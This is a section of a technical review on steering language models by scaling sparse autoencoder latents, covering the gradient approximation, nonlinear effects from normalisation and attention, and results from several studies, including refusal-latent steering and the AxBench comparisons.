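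Even without curvature, a concept may have more than one correct direction. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares SAE directions for "smile" and "anime" with directions from another method. Their cosine similarities were close to zero, although both methods can make the edits. This can happen when each direction only partly matches the target. If two directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target and otherwise differ at random, their similarity with each other is only about 0.09. A step along either direction raises the score for the target, but most of the step makes changes that the score doesn't measure.

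*MetaSteer* (2026) goes further and learns a different intervention for each context, on the grounds that one fixed vector can't suit every input if the concept's representation varies. But the direction of the edit then has to be worked out again for every input, so the method loses what made latent scaling attractive, which was being able to control the edit by adjusting a single number.

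## What happens when later layers process the steered vector?

SAEs for language models usually work on hidden states, so the steered vector still passes through the remaining layers. The result that matters comes after these layers, such as the probability of an answer or the share of requests the model refuses. For small steps, this result still changes roughly in proportion to the step size. How small the step must be depends on the model, the latent and the input.

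### The small-step approximation

Let F(x) be one number that the later layers compute from the hidden state x, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Moving x along d_i turns F into a function of the step alone, F(x + δd_i). By the chain rule, its slope at δ = 0 is d_i · ∇F(x), where the gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate of x. For small steps,

F(x + δd_i) ≈ F(x) + δ(d_i · ∇F(x))

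A gain of γ gives a step of (γ − 1)z_i, which changes F by about (γ − 1)z_i(d_i · ∇F(x)). This is the change in the latent's activation times the later layers' sensitivity to its direction. Even a strongly active latent has almost no effect if its direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. One backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradient needed to predict every latent's effect.

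The largest term the approximation omits is usually ½δ² times the second derivative along d_i, so doubling the step δ doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error.

Duan applies the same approximation to a model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The gradient becomes a matrix J(x) with one row per token, and the logits change by about δJ(x)d_i. The same rule applies to latent activations in a later layer's SAE, so a step on one latent can change others downstream.

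### What bends the response

Normalisation is one reason the effect is nonlinear. A transformer layer typically rescales a copy of the hidden state before processing it. Once the steering step is long compared with the rest of the vector, lengthening it further barely changes the rescaled copy, just as cosine similarity levels off. The rest of the vector shrinks in that copy, so the layer also loses information unrelated to the latent.

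Attention, which lets one token draw information from others, can bend the response the other way. Suppose a token draws on two earlier tokens, and someone steers only the second. Attention gives the second token a weight between 0 and 1 and passes on that weight times the token's value. If the step raises the second token's score by δ relative to the first, starting from a tie, the weight is 1/(1 + e^−δ). If the step also changes the value from 1 to 1 + δ, the results are:

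| Step δ | Weight | Value | Amount passed on | Small-step prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −1 | −0.12 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3 | 2.64 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 5 | 4.91 | 3.50 |

The prediction is accurate for a step of 0.1 but too low for larger positive steps, because the weight and the value rise together. A step of 2 raises the output by 2.14, while a step of −2 lowers it by only 0.62.

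The weight in this example saturates near 1, where it hardly responds to further increases. Saturation can also cause the opposite error, an underestimate. If a weight is already close to 0 or 1, its gradient is almost zero, so the small-step formula predicts almost no effect, but a large step back towards the middle could still have a big one.

Generated text can also change abruptly, because a small change in the logits may either leave the chosen word the same or replace it. If the word is replaced, the new one becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

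### How large can a step be?

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests the small-step approximation directly. Its theorem concerns a common shortcut, which is to estimate a latent's effect from ordinary prompts without editing anything. One records the latent's activation and the model's output on many prompts, fits a straight line, and uses the slope to predict what an edit will do. Let P be this prediction and A the average small-step effect computed from gradients. The theorem states that

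P − A = r + o − c

r compares the slope of the fitted line with the model's average local slope. Suppose an output is near 0 when the activation is 0 and near 1 when the activation is 4, and is flat around both values. The fitted line has a slope of 0.25, but a small change in the activation around either value barely changes the output. r is zero if the later layers are affine, but also if the hidden states follow a normal distribution, so the response can be nonlinear even when r = 0.

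The term o arises because prompts with a high activation also differ in other ways. If two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a line fitted to the output as a function of the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but steering that coordinate has no effect. The last term, c, is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity, which is zero for a fixed step.

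The identity is exact, and the gap was large. The researchers used one SAE in each of four models: GPT-2 (at the input to block 6), Gemma-2-2B (layer 12), Gemma-2-9B (layer 22) and Llama-3.1-8B (layer 16). Their prompts covered tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each task they picked the ten latents with the steepest fitted lines, which gave 380 latent-task pairs. They then moved the hidden state at the prompt's last token by a quarter of the standard deviation of hidden states along the latent's direction, computed over prompts with the same task, answer and length.

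The fitted slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and in three of the four models at least 40% had the wrong sign. The gradient predicted the sign correctly for all 380 pairs. A line through the origin relating measured to predicted effects had a slope between 0.997 and 1.000. However, the steering steps were tiny and typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%.

The researchers also tried larger steps on 756 pairs chosen by a different statistical method. The gradient predicted the right sign of the effect for 753 pairs at 2 standard deviations, 739 at 5 and 712 at 10. Agreement in sign is much weaker than proportionality, because an effect ten times smaller or larger than predicted still has the right sign.

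Steps scaled to the highest activation that each latent reached on the test prompts are more informative. With a step equal to that maximum, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the 756 pairs, depending on the model. With a step five times as large, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%. The gradient also became poor at identifying which candidate latent had the strongest effect. Across 28 combinations of model and task, it identified the right one 28 times with a step of one standard deviation, 16 times with a step of one maximum activation, and 5 times with a step of five times the maximum. Random choice would be right about three times.

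Even the good results at small steps have a limitation. The researchers steered in both directions and averaged:

[F(x + δd_i) − F(x − δd_i)] / 2δ

Averaging the upward and downward effects cancels the quadratic term, so a response can pass the test while being far from proportional in each direction. In the attention example, a step of 2 has an effect of 1.07 per unit upwards and 0.31 per unit downwards. The average, 0.69, is close to the true slope of 0.75.

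A separate test in the same study avoids this problem because it removes single latents (a gain of 0). The gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Within each task, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only 0.60 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 for Gemma-2-9B. For the Gemma models, the small-step formula therefore usually predicts the direction of an ordinary edit's effect correctly but often estimates its size poorly. When the researchers removed whole sets of latents and varied the scale of the edit, the error grew roughly as a quadratic term would predict, in proportion to the scale raised to a power between 1.5 and 2.5 in all four models.

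One of their prompts also shows that the length of a displacement is a poor measure of its effect. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing one latent raised this probability to 0.403. Removing another changed the hidden states four times as much but raised the probability only to 0.353. The gradient predicted both results.

### The same latent in different contexts

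The slope d_i · ∇F(x) depends on x, so a latent's effect can differ between prompts even if it is proportional to the step within each prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents each on the output of layer 12. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. If the later layers processed the latent's direction the same way in every context, all these changes would lie along one line, with lengths that depend on the activation.

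Hoang and colleagues distinguish latents tied to fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to, from latents that support an operation on the prompt's contents, such as copying an earlier word. The factual latents' effects more often had an orderly structure, though it usually spanned several directions. The operational latents' effects were mostly scattered. This makes sense because a latent that helps copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "river" more likely in another.

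The researchers used different methods to select the two groups of latents, and the groups differed greatly in size. For the ReLU SAE, they selected 12,900 latents for the city-country task but only five for copying word sequences. The evidence for a difference between the groups is therefore weaker than the evidence that single-direction effects are rare in both.

To isolate the effect of the latent, Hoang and colleagues compared two reconstructions, one decoded with the latent and one without it, instead of starting from the original hidden state. Both contain the same reconstruction error, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The error can still affect the result, because the later layers process a reconstruction and may respond differently to the same change than they would at the original vector.

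### Do crowded directions need smaller steps?

If the response were proportional to steering strength, the strength needed for a given effect would be the desired change divided by the slope. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this strength can be predicted from the decoder matrix alone, without running the model. The researchers steered latents related to refusal on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark, at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. For each latent, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points.

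Their main measure of crowding was the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between this measure and the required strength, among latents that reached the threshold. A negative value means more crowded latents tended to need less strength.

| Model and layer | Latents in SAE | Reached threshold | Median strength | Rank correlation |
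|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,000 | 88 of 100 | 3 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,000 | 89 of 100 | 3 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,000 | 73 of 100 | 3 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | 73 of 75 | 3 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,000 | 54 of 100 | 5 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,000 | 300 of 300 | 5 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,000 | 300 of 300 | 5 | −0.22 |

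At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, steering made so much of the text incoherent that Khan and colleagues excluded the results from their main analysis. In Qwen3-8B (layer 18), crowding was unrelated to the required strength among the 98 latents that reached the threshold. The 15 that did not reach it tended to be more crowded, which is the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

Crowding predicts how the latents rank by required strength better than it predicts the strength itself. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in this strength, partly because most latents had one of only a few grid values. The keyword test also missed 42.5% of refusals, so many of the recorded strengths are probably too high.

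Khan and colleagues suggest that a step along a crowded direction also pushes along its neighbours, which add to the effect if they promote refusal too. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the others. But that average direction came from the decoder directions of the selected latents, so latents near the middle of that group, and their neighbours, will tend to align with it anyway. Later layers also receive only the vector x + δd_i, so deleting every neighbouring latent from the SAE would leave the effect unchanged. Crowding is more plausibly a sign that d_i itself lies near directions the model uses for refusal.

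The same data provide a rough check of whether each latent's effect grows in proportion to the strength. If it did, the change in refusals at a strength of 1 would perfectly rank the latents by the strength they need. In Gemma-2-2B with the larger SAE, the rank correlation between the two was only −0.34, weaker than the correlation for crowding. Curved responses could explain this, but so could noise. If effects were proportional, a latent that gains ten points at a strength of 3 would gain about three at a strength of 1, and the refusal rate in pilot runs varied by three to four points with the wording of the prompts.

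A crowded latent may also have more side effects. Duan added a step of 1 to each of 300 latents in four models and measured how consistently the logits changed and how many later latents moved. In GPT-2 Small, crowding was the best predictor of these side effects, but other properties mattered more in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unclear whether the latents that need the least steering strength also have the fewest side effects.

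### Responses across a range of strengths

A threshold shows where a response reaches one level, but not how the response changes as strength varies. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured responses at several positive and negative strengths, using layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B and layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, all instruction-tuned versions. The largest strengths were 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama, which are 63%, 52% and 29% of the typical hidden-state lengths at those layers (about 1,577, 772 and 35).

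The table shows the percentage of Qwen's answers that contained a given kind of language. Latent 26221 is associated with disclaimers such as "as an AI", and latent 22082 with people making art. For latent 22082, the figure is the percentage of answers that use words such as "consciousness", "meaning" or "emotion".

| Strength | Disclaimers, latent 26221 | Philosophical words, latent 22082 |
|---|---|---|
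| −1,000 | 3.1 | 0 |
| −500 | 72.9 | 9.7 |
| 0 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| 500 | 34.4 | 98.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 91.7 |

The response of latent 22082 is nearly linear between −500 and 500 and flattens outside that range. Some flattening is inevitable, because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100.

Latent 26221 behaves very differently, since both raising and lowering it reduce disclaimers. At a strength of 1,000, each edit removed nearly all the disclaimers, but averaging the two directions, as in the test of gradients, would give an effect close to zero. At a strength of 500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with text in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label "AI disclaimer" describes the latent only near its usual activation.

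Damage to the text explains part of this change. At a strength of 500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which looks for very short answers and words repeated many times in a row, flagged none of them. The effect is cleaner in Gemma, where lowering one latent by 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, while the vocabulary stayed almost as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no further coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen. They don't conclude that such switches are rare, because the strengths that change Qwen's style already damage its text.

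Effects on behaviour don't simply add up either. Lowering any one of three Qwen latents by 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Lowering all three together produced normally structured sentences with meaningless codes in place of some of the content in 7 of 72 answers. The combined displacement is nearly twice as long as each single one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested single displacements of 1,000. One latent produced such codes in 1 of 90 answers, and random directions in 6 of 2,400. Five other sets of three latents, lowered by the same amount, produced none in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. The codes therefore depended on which directions were combined, as well as on the distance.

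### Does SAE steering beat simple baselines?

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, cast doubt on whether SAEs are useful for steering. It tests whether a model can follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. A second language model rates the answer's fluency, relevance to the instruction and use of the concept, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

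In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. Many latents detect a pattern in the input but have little influence on what the model writes. One latent in Gemma-2-2B responded strongly to the word "primary", but raising it had no useful effect at any strength. At high strength, the model just repeated "school". A latent for hair worked well at moderate strength but produced "hair hair hair" at high strength.

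To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues list the tokens that a decoder direction would favour if it went straight to the model's output. They then raise the latent sharply on a neutral prompt and measure how much more probable those tokens become. This output score was near zero for most latents in the first half of the network and higher in the last third, where fewer layers remain to transform the step.

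The table compares their results on Gemma-2-9B with those AxBench reported. LoRA and LoReFT train small additions to the model on examples of the concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled data.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
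| SAE, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, SAE steering scored about three times as high as AxBench had reported, but not all of this gain comes from choosing better latents. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any filtering, and the filter added only 0.083. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain the increase before filtering. The filter also drops concepts whose latents score poorly, while the baselines were evaluated on every concept.

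Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched latents in layers 17 and 32 of the same model to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. For several forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but remained behind prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so good labels may give much of the improvement that Arad and colleagues attribute to the filter. The method didn't work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

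The studies also choose and apply the strength differently. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench used one strength for all latents, while they chose among 20 values for each. Arad and colleagues chose among 14 values for each concept. If AxBench did use a single strength, its steps were probably too small for some latents and too large for others, because latents have different slopes, and this may partly explain its low scores. Arad and colleagues also use replacement write-back, so their steered vectors contain reconstruction error, which Jørgensen and Hansen avoid.

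None of these benchmark scores measures whether a latent's effect is proportional to steering strength. The score is usually zero without steering, because the concept is absent, and zero again with too much, because the text breaks down. The benchmark compares methods at the best strength in between. A latent could score well even if its effect appeared suddenly just below that strength, or score poorly even if its effect on the concept were perfectly proportional.

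In one example published by Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The answer received 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other ratings, for a combined score of 1.5. Testing whether the effect is proportional to steering strength would require plotting the concept rating alone against strength, separately for each latent.
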